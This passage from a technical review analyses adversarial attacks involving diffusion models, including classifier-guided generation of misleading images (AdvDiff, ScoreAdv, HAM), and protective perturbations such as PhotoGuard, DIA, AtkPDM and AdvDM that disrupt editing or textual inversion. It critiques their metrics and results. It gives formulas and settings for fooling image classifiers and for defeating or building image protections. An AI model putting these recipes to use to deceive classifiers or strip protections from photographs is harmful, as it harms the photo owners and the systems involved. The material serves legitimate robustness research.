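∇ log p_t(x_t | c, y_a) = ∇ log p_t(x_t | c) + ∇ log p(y_a | x_t, c).

The first term on the right is the score that the network already estimates. Multiplying everything by −σ_t and adding a strength w gives a new noise prediction:

ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − w σ_t ∇ log p(y_a | x_t, c).

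This is ordinary classifier guidance with a wrong label. If both terms were exact, w = 1 would make the sampler draw mushroom pictures that the classifier labels y_a, in proportion to how often they occur naturally. A larger w favours pictures to which the classifier gives a higher probability of being y_a.

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, derive a version for random samplers. One sampling step draws the next state x_s from a Gaussian with centre μ and standard deviation r. If r is small, log p(y_a | x_s) is almost linear near μ, with some gradient g, and the guided density is proportional to

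exp(−‖x_s − μ‖²/(2r²) + g · (x_s − μ)).

Completing the square gives a Gaussian with the same standard deviation, centred at μ + r² g. The attack therefore takes an ordinary sampling step and then adds w r² g. With r = 0.1, w = 1 and a gradient of 5 at some pixel, the added term is 0.05 at that pixel. A deterministic sampler has r = 0, which makes this term zero, so the attack changes the noise prediction instead.

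### Where to take the gradient

The formula needs the probability that the finished picture will get the label y_a. If p_f is the classifier's output, this is an average over all clean images of class c that could have produced x_t:

p(y_a | x_t, c) = E[ p_f(y_a | x_0) | x_t, c ].

Computing the average would take many complete sampling runs at every step, so attackers use one of three approximations.

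The method that takes the least compute is to give the classifier the noisy state itself. This needs one forward and one backward pass through the classifier and none through the diffusion network, although a latent model also needs passes through its decoder. But a classifier trained on clean images can't reliably classify very noisy ones, and Dai and colleagues found this guidance ineffective early in sampling. They suggest training a separate classifier, presumably on noisy images. To be useful in an attack, it would have to learn the victim model's mistakes as well as the correct labels.

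An attacker can instead give the classifier the clean estimate x̂_0. This takes one more call to the diffusion network, and computing the exact gradient also requires a backward pass through that network. Early in sampling, the estimate is a blurry average of the possible clean images, and the classifier's output for this average isn't the same as its average output over those images.

The third option is to run all the remaining steps and classify the finished image. The classifier then gets the kind of input it was built for, but every push needs a new simulated run. For pushes at each of the last 12 steps, these runs take 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 network calls, each with a backward pass.

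The choice also affects what the attack changes. In the earlier Gaussian example, one direction shifted the lighting (s = 1) and the other added a fine checkerboard (s = 0.1). Suppose the classifier's gradient is equally large in both directions. The table gives the size of the checkerboard relative to the lighting change in the finished picture after a single push.

| Gradient | Push halfway, t = 0.5 | Push near the end, t = 0.1 |
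|---|---|---|
| From the classifier alone, added to the noisy state | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Backpropagated from the finished picture | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Backpropagated from the clean estimate | 0.003 | 0.30 |

A direct attack on the finished pixels would give 1. Backpropagating through the diffusion network suppresses the checkerboard more strongly, but timing matters at least as much. Near the end of sampling, few steps remain to remove a fine pattern, so much of it survives with any of the three gradients. This is a problem for attacks that aim to change content, because classifiers give their useful gradients in these same late steps.

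### Three attacks that push during sampling

AdvDiff gives the classifier the noisy state. On ImageNet it uses a latent model with 200 sampling steps and, if its settings mean what they seem to, pushes only during the last fifth of them. It then repeats the whole run, five times in all, and changes the starting noise between runs:

x_T ← x_T + a ∇_{x_0} log p_f(y_a | x_0), with a = 0.5.

This copies the gradient from the finished image directly to the starting noise, much like the shortcut that Dou and colleagues proposed. Dai and colleagues justify it with a linear approximation around x_0, but x_T is almost pure noise, far outside the region where that approximation could hold. Dai and colleagues also found that the gradients added during sampling already succeed often enough that few repeats are needed, and that many repeats harm the image.

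*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) uses the same push with a pixel-based model and 1,000 sampling steps. It applies the push in the final part of the run and changes the starting noise over three rounds. When the victim is a face recognition system, the method gives the victim the clean estimate instead of the noisy state, but adds the resulting gradient directly to the noisy state without passing it back through the diffusion network. This saves a backward pass but loses the extra filtering, so the method belongs in the first row of the table above.

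ScoreAdv can also use a reference photograph to keep the picture natural. It first computes a map m, with values from 0 to 1, of the regions that the classifier relies on to recognise the photograph's true class. After each push, it blends in the photograph, with noise added to match the current level:

x_s ← (1 − m) ⊙ x_s + m ⊙ x_s^ref.

Where m is close to 1, this overwrites the attack with the real object, so most of the adversarial change ends up in the surroundings. The object should therefore stay intact, at least when the attacker supplies a photograph.

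The third attack always starts from a photograph. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, presented it at the AAAI conference under the name HAM, for hierarchical attack with manifold awareness. It runs a 30-step sampler backwards from the photograph for 12 steps, then runs forwards again and changes the latent z_t at each of those 12 steps. It doesn't aim for a particular wrong label, only away from the true one. Each change uses the gradient from the finished, decoded picture, combined with momentum from earlier steps. If g is the result, the update is

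z_t ← z_t + η_t · sign( g − (g · ε_θ / ‖ε_θ‖²) ε_θ ), with η_t = 0.035 σ_t/σ_12.

The subtraction removes the part of g that points along the noise prediction, which is meant to keep the latent close to those of natural images. HAM then gives each channel of the latent the mean and standard deviation it had in the clean run, and takes a denoising step without a prompt. In this step, HAM skips the layers that take the prompt as input and instead applies a second time the network's self-attention, which relates parts of the image to one another.

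These safeguards are weaker than they sound. The subtraction removes one direction out of thousands, and taking the sign afterwards can bring some of it back. Matching means and standard deviations doesn't remove patterns, just as checking them didn't detect a checkerboard in the starting noise. The prompt-free step has clearer support. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered the Fréchet inception distance from 69.7 to 62.9, although it didn't improve transfer by itself. Transfer improved when they added momentum and projection together, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

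### Success on the target classifier and on others

An attacker who can't get the weights of the target classifier can attack a public one and hope that the image transfers. Huang and Tang tested white-box success and transfer on 1,000 ImageNet images, with PGD on the pixels as a baseline. The first number in each table cell is the success rate on the classifier that supplied the gradient, and the second is the average over nine others.

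| Classifier that supplied the gradient | PGD | AdvDiff | ScoreAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.4% / 23.8% | 92.1% / 49.7% | 97.6% / 51.2% |
| VGG-19 | 97.5% / 20.8% | 94.7% / 43.7% | 100% / 50.9% |
| Inception v3 | 94.2% / 18.9% | 91.4% / 44.4% | 93.4% / 49.8% |
| ViT-B | 86.4% / 25.0% | 90.1% / 50.3% | 88.7% / 57.3% |

With white-box access, a diffusion model adds little because PGD already succeeds almost every time. Both diffusion attacks transfer to other classifiers about twice as well as PGD, or better. The transfer rates probably count any wrong label as a success, since even PGD would rarely make a different classifier choose one particular label out of 1,000. If so, some of these errors would occur without any attack. In a similar test by Wang and colleagues, nine classifiers mislabelled an average of 11.9% of unaltered photographs.

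PGD is also a weak baseline for transfer. Huang and Tang ran a pixel attack that combines four techniques for improving transfer, with gradients from ResNet-50. It fooled Inception v3 51.3% of the time and ViT-B 44.8%, compared with 46.7% and 40.1% for ScoreAdv, and the two attacks were nearly equal on a third classifier. ScoreAdv's advantage over a good pixel attack is therefore mainly that its images look better.

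Even that advantage depends on how strong the pixel attack is. Huang and Tang report an average PSNR of 23.9 for PGD and 30.8 for ScoreAdv, where higher means closer to the original. A PGD attack with the common limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255 has a PSNR of at least about 30.1. Their PGD attack must have changed pixels by about 16 levels on average. A weaker attack would probably have come close to ScoreAdv on this measure, though it might have transferred less well.

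Wang and colleagues didn't compare HAM with plain PGD, but they did compare it with DIM, a pixel attack designed to transfer to other classifiers. When ResNet-50 supplied the gradient, HAM fooled it 95.2% of the time and DIM 95.3%. On the nine other classifiers, HAM averaged 66.6% and DIM 45.4%. HAM's pictures were also closer to the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.197 compared with 0.411, even though DIM limits how much each pixel can change and HAM doesn't.

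The same experiment allows a rough comparison between adding the gradient at many steps and changing only the starting noise. ACA, an earlier diffusion attack, recovers the starting noise of a photograph and changes only that. It transferred almost as well as HAM, at 63.9%, and did better when Inception v3 supplied the gradient, at 62.3% compared with HAM's 56.1%. But its pictures differed far more from the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.725, and each took over 200 seconds, compared with HAM's 22. HAM's pictures may stay closer to the originals largely because it goes back only 12 steps, which preserves most of the photograph's layout.

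Transfer rates from different papers don't agree well enough to rank the attacks. Dai and colleagues report that AdvDiff images made with ResNet-50 fool Inception v3 14.9% of the time, compared with 38.6% for AutoAttack. Huang and Tang report 47.2% for AdvDiff with the same two classifiers. They may have used AdvDiff's other version, which only pushes away from the true label and reached 42.7% in the original tests.

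*NatADiff* (2025) describes its samples as highly transferable, but in Huang and Tang's comparison they fooled Inception v3 only 18.7% of the time and ViT-B 6.6%. In Wang and colleagues' test, the same two classifiers mislabelled 19.5% and 6.3% of unaltered photographs. If the two tests used similar images, the attack hardly transferred at all in Huang and Tang's comparison.

### A change of content or faint noise

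The classifier's gradient points in the direction that raises the wrong label's probability fastest, whether or not the change looks natural. For an ordinary classifier, that direction is often a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels. An attacker who wants a natural picture would rather change something visible, such as the shape of the mushroom's cap or the ground around it. Each denoising step removes some of the pattern, as it would remove any noise, and the attack adds more at the next step. Dai and colleagues saw this effect as noisy textures in the pictures when they raised the strength w from 0.7 to 10.

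Purification indirectly tests which kind of change fooled the classifier, because it removes fine patterns but has little effect on lighting or shape. In Dai and colleagues' tests, DiffPure reduced AdvDiff's success on ResNet-50 from 99.8% to 41.6%. Fine patterns therefore probably caused many of the errors, although some pictures may have been so close to the classifier's decision boundary that any small change would restore the right label. The version that only pushes away from the true label still succeeded 75.2% of the time after purification, so it may change content more. It also reduced image quality more, with a Fréchet inception distance of 22.8, compared with 16.2 for standard AdvDiff and 12.3 for the unguided model.

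Augustin and colleagues give the best evidence that a diffusion model can limit the adversarial noise produced by following a fragile classifier's gradient. Their method, DiG-IN, changes the starting noise and the prompt vectors instead of adding a gradient to the state during sampling. They found that using the diffusion model strongly biased the results toward meaningful changes over adversarial noise, and they link this finding to the use of diffusion models for purification.

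DiG-IN searches for images that strongly activate a single unit inside a classifier, and compares its results with those of an earlier attack that had the same goal. The earlier attack reached higher activations, but mostly by producing artificial patterns. For a unit linked to fiddler crabs, DiG-IN instead made the sand in the background more prominent. The restraint therefore lowers the activations but makes the images much more informative about what the classifier responds to.

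Augustin and colleagues got their best results by combining the diffusion model with a loss averaged over several random crops of each picture, with Gaussian noise added to each crop. A faint pattern tuned to exact pixel positions is less likely to work in all of these versions, while a change in the object is still visible in most of them. The averaged gradients were concentrated much more on the object. An attack that adds an adversarial gradient during sampling could use the same averaging, but it would need more passes through the classifier.

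Restraint creates a different problem for an attacker, because the image may really come to show the new class. If a picture requested as a wallaby comes to look like a wombat, a classifier that labels it "wombat" is right and hasn't been fooled. In another experiment, Augustin and colleagues changed photographs so that a classifier would assign a chosen new class, and asked 30 people to rate the results. The participants judged 76% of the images realistic and said 81% showed meaningful features of the new class. The method also put the new class in the prompt, so these results weren't due to the classifier's gradient alone.

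So the attacker needs a visible change that misleads the classifier but leaves the object alone. Augustin and colleagues produced such a change by starting from a picture of a fireboat and increasing a feature that their classifier associates with great white sharks. The water surface changed and the classifier's prediction became "great white shark", but the fireboat was still clearly visible and nothing in the picture looked like a shark.

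Errors of this kind can also appear in ordinary photographs. DiG-IN showed that a CLIP-based classifier confuses stone bridges with steel ones, and the classifier labels 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts as "steel arch bridge". Finding the same mistake in real photographs is strong evidence of a weakness in the classifier, and this evidence doesn't depend on whether anyone thinks a generated picture looks natural.

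DiG-IN's results don't transfer directly to AdvDiff, ScoreAdv or HAM, because an optimised starting noise passes through every sampling step, while an adversarial gradient added late in sampling passes through only a few. Restricting the search to images the diffusion model can generate also misses any mistakes the classifier makes on things the model can't generate.

### Whether the pictures are natural

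An attack is called "unrestricted" when it sets no per-pixel limit, so researchers need other evidence that its pictures look normal. *SCOOTER* (2025), which proposes a way for people to evaluate such pictures, found that many papers don't assess image quality. Others use only automatic measures, which predict human perception poorly.

These measures also depend heavily on the choice of reference images, as two results for AdvDiff show. Dai and colleagues report an LPIPS of 0.03, which would make the attacked pictures almost identical to their references. Zhao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ObjectAdv*, tested the same attack and got 0.70. They compared its output with photographs that AdvDiff is not designed to reproduce, while Dai and colleagues probably compared it with pictures generated without the attack. Neither score establishes whether a person would find the pictures natural.

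Zhao and colleagues then counted an attack as successful only if the image passed a quality filter. When the filter required a PSNR above 22, AdvDiff's success rate on ResNet-50 fell from 98.8% to 1.2%, but this filter again penalises AdvDiff for not copying a photograph. With a filter based on the Fréchet inception distance, the success rate was 85.2%, though it isn't clear how this distance, which compares sets of images, can filter single ones.

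The PSNR filter is fairer to attacks that start from a photograph. One of these is DiffAttack, which is unrelated to the attack on purification with the same name. Its average success over six classifiers fell from 67.8% to 36.7%, while Zhao and colleagues' own attack, which changes only the region around the object, fell only from 54.3% to 50.4%. They conclude that earlier diffusion attacks transfer well mainly by distorting the picture. The filter favours their method, which copies the background from the photograph, but the conclusion is plausible because a badly distorted picture can confuse any classifier.

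### Whether the true label survives

Dai and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as an image generated for class y that the classifier doesn't label y. The definition takes the true label from the requested class, not from what the image shows, so when the generator produces an image of a different class, a correct label from the classifier counts as an error.

They call this problem label flipping and tested for it on handwritten digits. Twenty people each judged 50 attacked digits from AdvDiff and 50 from an older attack based on a generative adversarial network. The participants marked the digit as flipped in 102 of 1,000 judgements for AdvDiff and 425 of 1,000 for the older attack. About a tenth of AdvDiff's apparent successes on digits may therefore not be mistakes by the classifier. The study didn't include the ImageNet images behind the main results, and Huang and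 Tang report no human check of labels.

Such a check isn't difficult, and *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes one for an attack that also used a generative adversarial network. Three people labelled each of 4,800 attacked pictures, and the majority agreed with the intended label 99.2% of the time. They had only 12 quite different kinds of scene and object to choose from, so this was easier than telling apart ImageNet's many dog breeds. The same study also measured naturalness directly, with ordinary generated pictures as a suitable control. People said that 74.7% of the ordinary pictures looked real, compared with 70.8% to 74.3% of the attacked ones.

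Stronger guidance makes flipping more likely. *NatADiff* reports that strong guidance occasionally made the wrong class appear in the picture, so the researchers chose a cautious setting. An attacker who tunes the strength for the highest success rate, without looking at the pictures, would have no reason to limit it.

High transfer can result from the same problem. If a picture really shows the wrong class, every good classifier will give the wrong label, and the attack will seem to transfer perfectly. ScoreAdv's face recognition results need checking for this reason. Pictures made to match a target person on one system also matched on a second system 97.5% of the time, compared with 24.0% for the best earlier attack in that test. The attack may have found a weakness that both systems share, or the faces may actually look like the target. Asking people whether each pair of faces shows the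 same person would distinguish between these explanations.

The label also matters when researchers train a classifier on these pictures. Dai and colleagues trained a digit classifier on AdvDiff's output, which raised its accuracy under the same attack from 7.9% to 32.0%. Training on PGD examples gave only 13.5%, although it worked well against PGD itself. In this kind of training, the requested class serves as the correct label. If one picture in ten shows a different digit, the classifier is trained on wrong labels for those pictures, and a test on similar pictures will count some correct answers as errors.

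## Perturbing an input image to corrupt its latent

When the owner of a photograph posts it with a protective perturbation δ, the person who later edits it still chooses the prompt, the starting noise and the sampler. The perturbation can therefore disrupt the edit only through how the model processes the photograph. In a latent diffusion model, the encoder is the first network to process it.

### PhotoGuard's two attacks

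PhotoGuard is an early protection of this kind, which Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*. Its encoder attack searches for the δ that solves

minimise ‖𝓔(x + δ) − z_target‖², with every entry of δ between −b and b.

The target z_target can be the latent of a plain grey image. Salman and colleagues ran PGD for 200 updates of 2/255 each and set b to 16/255, which is 16 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. (Their published pseudocode subtracts the clipped perturbation from the already altered image at every update, so the total change could grow far beyond b. A correct implementation subtracts it from the original.)

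An editing model given the protected photograph starts from a latent close to that of a grey image, but it still receives the prompt. In one example, Salman and colleagues turned a photograph of two men watching tennis into a wedding picture. When they applied the encoder attack to the photograph first, the edit had visible faults but still showed two men in wedding suits.

PhotoGuard's second attack aims at the finished picture instead:

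minimise ‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖²,

where f is the whole editing process, from the encoder through every denoising step to the decoder. With this attack, the wedding suits disappeared. However, f also depends on the prompt and the random draws, and the owner doesn't know either in advance.

The second attack also ran out of memory on a graphics card with 40 gigabytes, so Salman and colleagues backpropagated through only a few denoising steps. Checkpointing would have solved the memory problem, but the attack would still have been slow. Their edits used 100 steps with two noise predictions per step, so by the rough count used earlier, one full gradient would take as long as 800 forward passes through the denoising network, and 200 updates would take as long as 160,000. The encoder attack needs only 200 forward and backward passes through the encoder. *MIRAGE* (2026) gives the computational demands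 of the second attack as the reason later protections concentrated on latent models and their encoders. One of these, EditShield, uses no target and pushes the latent as far as possible from the original, according to *DCT-Shield* (2025).

Salman and colleagues compared 60 edits of protected photographs with edits of the unprotected originals. Lower PSNR and SSIM (structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures) mean the protection changed the edit more.

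| Change to the photograph | Fréchet inception distance | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same strength | 82.6 | 19.2 | 0.75 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 14.9 | 0.58 |
| Attack through the sampler | 167.6 | 13.6 | 0.50 |

The attack through the sampler did the most damage. The encoder attack used far less computation and, depending on the measure, achieved 56% to 76% of the sampler attack's effect beyond that of random noise.

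The edits after random noise have a PSNR of 19.2 against the normal ones, or a typical difference of 28 brightness levels per pixel value, although Salman and colleagues describe them as almost identical. Any small change to the input therefore alters the edit noticeably, so the random-noise row is an essential control. They also searched for a seed that gave a realistic edit of the untouched photograph, then reused it for the protected one. Reusing the seed isolates the effect of δ, but choosing it this way favours the untouched photograph. Someone who wants to edit a protected picture could search for a seed that suits that picture.

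### Attacking one module at a time

The attacks on single components of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* also show which parts are weakest. If h_m is the output of module m, each attack uses PGD to

maximise ‖h_m(x + δ, c) − h_m(x, c)‖.

The researchers attacked eight modules: two in the encoding stage, two in the decoding stage, and four kinds of layer in the denoising network (residual blocks, self-attention, cross-attention and feed-forward layers). For the denoising layers, they tried to disrupt the output at all 15 sampling steps. The limit b was 0.1, and PGD made 15 updates of 0.01.

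They measured damage by CLIP similarity to the prompt, by Fréchet inception distance and Inception Score, and by comparing each edit with the edit of the untouched photograph using PSNR, SSIM and multi-scale SSIM. A lower CLIP score means more damage. The table gives the CLIP scores for edits of whole images and for inpainting, in which the model keeps the main object and redraws its surroundings.

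| Module attacked | Whole image | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 33.82 | 33.04 |
| Quantisation layer after the encoder | 34.54 | 34.05 |
| Residual blocks | 29.89 | 33.44 |
| Self-attention | 32.37 | 33.61 |
| Cross-attention | 34.48 | 33.50 |
| Feed-forward layers | 31.72 | 33.57 |
| Layer before the decoder | 33.17 | 33.69 |
| Decoder | 34.14 | 34.17 |
| None (Gaussian noise) | 34.18 | 34.31 |
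| None (untouched photograph) | 34.74 | 34.40 |

For whole-image edits, the residual blocks were clearly the weakest part, and attacking them also changed the edits most by all three similarity measures. For inpainting, attacking the encoder lowered the prompt score most, although all the differences were small. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, attacking the layer before the decoder lowered the whole-image score to 27.61, slightly below the 27.98 from attacking the residual blocks. The weakest module therefore depends on the model and the task.

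Attacking cross-attention hardly affected whole-image edits. The researchers suggest that the prompt dominates these layers, so changing the photograph has little effect on them. In their results, the attacks on cross-attention and the quantisation layer didn't lower the prompt score more than Gaussian noise did, although they state that every attack did.

The comparison doesn't fully separate the modules, because every perturbation starts in the pixels and passes through the encoder. An attack on the residual blocks also backpropagates through the encoder, so it can exploit weaknesses in both. Its success shows that the residual blocks are a good target for someone who perturbs a photograph, but they might be much harder to disrupt behind a more robust encoder.

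The perturbations also worked with prompts that the search hadn't used, which matters to an owner who can't predict the edit. When the researchers tested perturbations aimed at the residual blocks with another prompt for the same photograph, the score was 28.27, lower than with the original prompt. But the prompts for each photograph described similar scenes, so this doesn't show that the protection would work against a very different one.

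### Disrupting inversion

Many editing methods first invert the image to recover noise, then run the sampler forwards from that noise with a new prompt. Starting from this noise helps preserve the picture's layout and the identity of the people in it. *DIA* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2025) attacks this process. Since DDIM inversion adds no random noise, the image's owner can compute nearly the same path that the editor's software will follow, if both use the same model and similar settings.

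Let z_0 = 𝓔(x + δ) be the latent of the protected photograph, I(z_0) the starting noise that inversion recovers from it, and R(x + δ) the picture reconstructed from that noise. The attack has two versions:

- **DIA-PT** maximises ‖I(z_0) − z_0‖², the total change during inversion.
- **DIA-R** maximises ‖R(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖², the error of the reconstruction.

In DIA-PT, the gradient treats the subtracted z_0 as a constant, so the distance grows if the recovered noise's norm grows or the noise turns away from the latent. Either change makes the noise less like an ordinary Gaussian draw, which is probably why sampling from it goes wrong. The supplement to *DIA* also tests a version that subtracts only α_T z_0, the small part of the latent that survives in the noise. This version was weaker. With the editing method MasaCtrl, it lowered CLIP similarity to the prompt from 25.0 to 21.9, while DIA-PT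 lowered it to 18.3.

To save memory, the attack uses a form of gradient checkpointing. The search used ten DDIM steps in each direction and 20 updates.

Hong and colleagues tested the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 700 images and nine combinations of inversion and editing methods, limiting the change to each pixel value to 0.05. They compared it with PhotoGuard, PID (another encoder attack) and AdvDM, which raises the noise-prediction error. The table gives the CLIP similarity between the edit and its prompt, averaged over all nine combinations and separately for three of them. Prompt-to-Prompt edits images by controlling the cross-attention layers.

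| Protection | Average of nine | Negative-prompt inversion, Prompt-to-Prompt | DDIM inversion, Prompt-to-Prompt | DDIM inversion, plain DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 25.5 | 25.9 | 25.7 |
| PhotoGuard | 23.8 | 21.7 | 25.9 | 24.6 |
| PID | 24.3 | 23.2 | 26.0 | 21.2 |
| AdvDM | 22.8 | 19.0 | 26.2 | 24.5 |
| DIA-PT | 21.4 | 17.5 | 26.0 | 23.5 |
| DIA-R | 20.5 | 15.1 | 26.0 | 23.5 |

DIA-R did the most damage on average, even though its perturbation was fainter than PhotoGuard's (a PSNR of 40.3 compared with 33.8) and it used a third as many updates. It also damaged regions that the edit should have left unchanged, where PSNR fell from 24.4 without protection to 16.3 with DIA-R and 19.7 with PhotoGuard.

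However, no protection reduced prompt-following when the editor combined DDIM inversion with Prompt-to-Prompt. DIA also failed when the editor combined direct inversion with Prompt-to-Prompt. Hong and colleagues explain that both combinations preserve little of the original image even without protection. If so, a perturbation has little to disrupt, because the model generates the picture mostly from the prompt. With plain DDIM, PID did better than either version of DIA, but its perturbation was much more visible, with a PSNR of 28.4.

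All the protections got weaker as the editor used more sampling steps, though DIA held up better than the others. Hong and colleagues think smaller steps let the model repair more of the damage. Their comparison has no random-noise control, so part of the drop in each column might have occurred with any change to the photograph. Random noise is unlikely to explain a drop from 25.5 to 15.1, but it might explain some of the smaller drops.

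### Whether the encoder is the weak point

All these attacks reach the denoising network through an encoder. *Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024) argues that they work because of the encoder, and that diffusion models which operate directly on pixels are much more robust. The paper tests three latent models and three pixel models. Two of the pixel models are stages of DeepFloyd IF, a cascade in which one model makes a small picture and others enlarge it. *BlurGuard* (2025) describes cascaded designs as the main alternative to latent diffusion for large images.

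Xue and Chen used PGD to raise the noise-prediction error, then edited each photograph by adding noise and denoising it. The table gives the LPIPS distance between the edit and the original photograph, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID) of the edits, at a perturbation limit of 16/255. In each cell, the first number is for untouched photographs and the second is for attacked ones.

| Model | Works on | LPIPS | FID |
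|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | Latents | 0.44 → 0.70 | 131 → 220 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latents | 0.20 → 0.62 | 45 → 226 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 0.21 → 0.26 | 109 → 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 1 | Pixels | 0.14 → 0.15 | 186 → 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 2 | Pixels | 0.15 → 0.21 | 85 → 86 |

The difference is very large. Even with perturbations limited to 4/255, the attack raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's FID from 45 to 113. PhotoGuard's attack through the whole sampler also failed on pixel models, although Xue and Chen show this with example images rather than scores.

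Some of the comparisons are fairer than others. DeepFloyd's first stage works at only 64 × 64 pixels, so the perturbation has far fewer values over which to add up. The second stage receives a small copy of the picture as a guide, and Xue and Chen left that copy unchanged during the attack. The fairest comparison is between DiT and Guided Diffusion because both were trained on ImageNet and work at 256 × 256 pixels. But DiT is a transformer, while Guided Diffusion uses a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input through a series of layers and then enlarges it again, so the encoder isn't the only difference between them.

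Xue and Chen's explanation is that the encoder amplifies the perturbation. Earlier measurements had found changes in the latent up to ten times as large as the changes in the pixels. A pixel model instead receives the perturbation at its original size, mixed with random noise that the model has learned to remove. This explanation is incomplete, because DiffPure also works directly on pixels and attackers still fooled the classifier behind it. Evidently, enough of a perturbation can survive a pixel model to mislead a classifier, though visibly ruining the picture is much harder.

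In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) isolated the encoder's role within a single model by attacking Stable Diffusion's latents directly, without a gradient through the encoder. They then fine-tuned the model on the altered latents. It produced pictures much like its training images, so the attack had barely disrupted training. This is more direct evidence that the encoder matters, but the experiment was small, and the result must depend on how far the attack could move the latents.

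Yang and colleagues also attacked the noise-prediction loss of a pixel model and examined the internal activations of its U-Net. Activations in the middle of the network hardly changed. Larger differences appeared in the later layers, then shrank before the output.

### An attack on a pixel model's internal features

In *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, Shih, Peng and colleagues (2024) attack those middle features directly. Their method, AtkPDM, adds noise to the clean photograph and the perturbed one, passes both through the U-Net, and increases the distance between the two sets of middle features. It compares the sets' means and covariances with the same formula that the Fréchet inception distance uses for sets of images. Each update uses one randomly chosen noise level, so the attack never runs the whole sampler while optimizing the perturbation.

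The method limits how much the perturbation changes the features an image classifier extracts, as a stand-in for visible change, rather than limiting the change to each pixel. A second version, AtkPDM+, adjusts the photograph's latent in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which the model under attack doesn't use, and decodes the result. This makes the changes look more natural. A search of 300 updates takes about five minutes and 24 gigabytes of memory.

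Shih and colleagues tested three pixel models, one each for churches, cats and faces, with 30 images per model. For churches, they also ran the search with the noise-prediction loss in place of the feature loss. Both searches changed the photograph by an LPIPS of 0.13, but the edit changed by 0.33 with the feature loss and only 0.08 with the noise-prediction loss. This is good evidence that the attack in Xue and Chen's main test missed a real weakness.

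The researchers also applied AtkPDM to latent models, which allows a rough comparison between the two kinds of model. In each cell of the table, the first number is the LPIPS between the original and perturbed photographs, and the second is the LPIPS between their edited versions.

| Subject | Pixel model | Latent model |
|---|---|---|
| Churches | 0.26 → 0.40 | 0.24 → 0.74 |
| Cats | 0.29 → 0.39 | 0.25 → 0.72 |
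| Faces | 0.36 → 0.40 | 0.31 → 0.78 |

The same attack did almost twice as much damage to the latent models' edits as to the pixel model's, with slightly smaller changes to the photograph. When the pixel model edited faces, the attack changed the edit barely more than the photograph. AtkPDM+ changed the edits of faces twice as much as the photographs (0.24 versus 0.12). These results support Xue and Chen's claim that latent models are easier to attack, but contradict the broader claim that pixel models resist attack.

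DeepFloyd IF is the only model that both groups tested, and their results on it nearly agree. AtkPDM+ changed the photographs by an LPIPS of 0.06 and the edits by 0.10. An older attack changed the edits by 0.36, but only by changing the photographs by 0.46. Xue and Chen's attack increased the distance between the second stage's edits and the original photographs from 0.15 to 0.21. These last two figures use a different reference picture, so they aren't directly comparable with the others, but neither group found a faint perturbation that badly damaged DeepFloyd's edits.

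The rest of the comparison also depends on which image the edits are measured against. Xue and Chen measured how far an edit was from the original photograph, but an edit may differ widely from the original even without an attack. Shih and colleagues measured how far it was from an edit of the clean photograph made with the same seed, so even a harmless difference counts as damage. In their tests of the pixel models, neither group asked people whether the edits were still usable.

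The sizes of the perturbations are also hard to compare. PSNR would normally help, but Shih and colleagues report values near 28 even for pairs of images with an SSIM of only 0.14. Storing squared differences as 8-bit numbers makes them overflow and gives unrelated images a PSNR of about 27.9, so an error of this kind seems likely. Without reliable PSNR values, we can't tell whether the perturbations would fit within Xue and Chen's limit of 16/255.

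Xue and Chen therefore show that common attacks do little visible damage to several pixel models at a perturbation size that ruins edits by latent models. As with DiffPure, the failure of known attacks doesn't prove that a model is robust. Shih and colleagues show that an attack with a better-chosen loss can damage edits by three specialised pixel models if it can change the photograph somewhat more freely. Researchers could find out how much of the remaining gap comes from the encoder by training a pixel model and a latent model on the same data with similar denoising networks, then attacking both with the feature loss and the same limit on how much each pixel can change.

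## Perturbing an input image to raise the noise-prediction error

An encoder attack does not use the denoising network. In *Adversarial Example Does Good*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduce AdvDM, an attack that uses the network's training loss. It searches for a faint change to an image that maximizes the network's noise-prediction error. They designed it mainly to counter textual inversion, which learns a new text vector from a few of an artist's pictures without changing the model's weights.

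### AdvDM

Liang and colleagues want an image to which the diffusion model assigns low probability. Calculating the model's probability density takes too much computation, so they instead raise its training loss, which is an upper bound on the negative log-density. This is a reasonable substitute, but it doesn't guarantee a less probable image, because the bound can rise while the negative log-density stays the same.

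The search applies PGD to the training loss, as described earlier, without running the sampler. Each update uses a new random noise level and new noise.

Liang and colleagues tested AdvDM on a latent diffusion model from 2022, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 over 40 updates. They ran textual inversion on groups of five photographs and generated 50 pictures from each learned vector. For aeroplanes, AdvDM raised the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between the generated and real pictures from 39 to 170. A smaller test, also on aeroplanes, compared AdvDM with other perturbations of the same maximum size. Its measures included precision, which is roughly the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of the real ones.

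| Target of the perturbation | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 55.2 | 0.547 |
| An image classifier | 56.9 | 0.306 |
| The encoder | 175.3 | 0.023 |
| The noise-prediction loss (AdvDM) | 186.1 | 0.037 |

In the classifier row, which serves as a control, a perturbation aimed at the wrong network hardly changed the FID but cut precision by almost half, so a drop in precision alone is weak evidence that an attack works. The encoder attack did nearly as well as AdvDM on FID and lowered precision more, so using the denoising network added little here.

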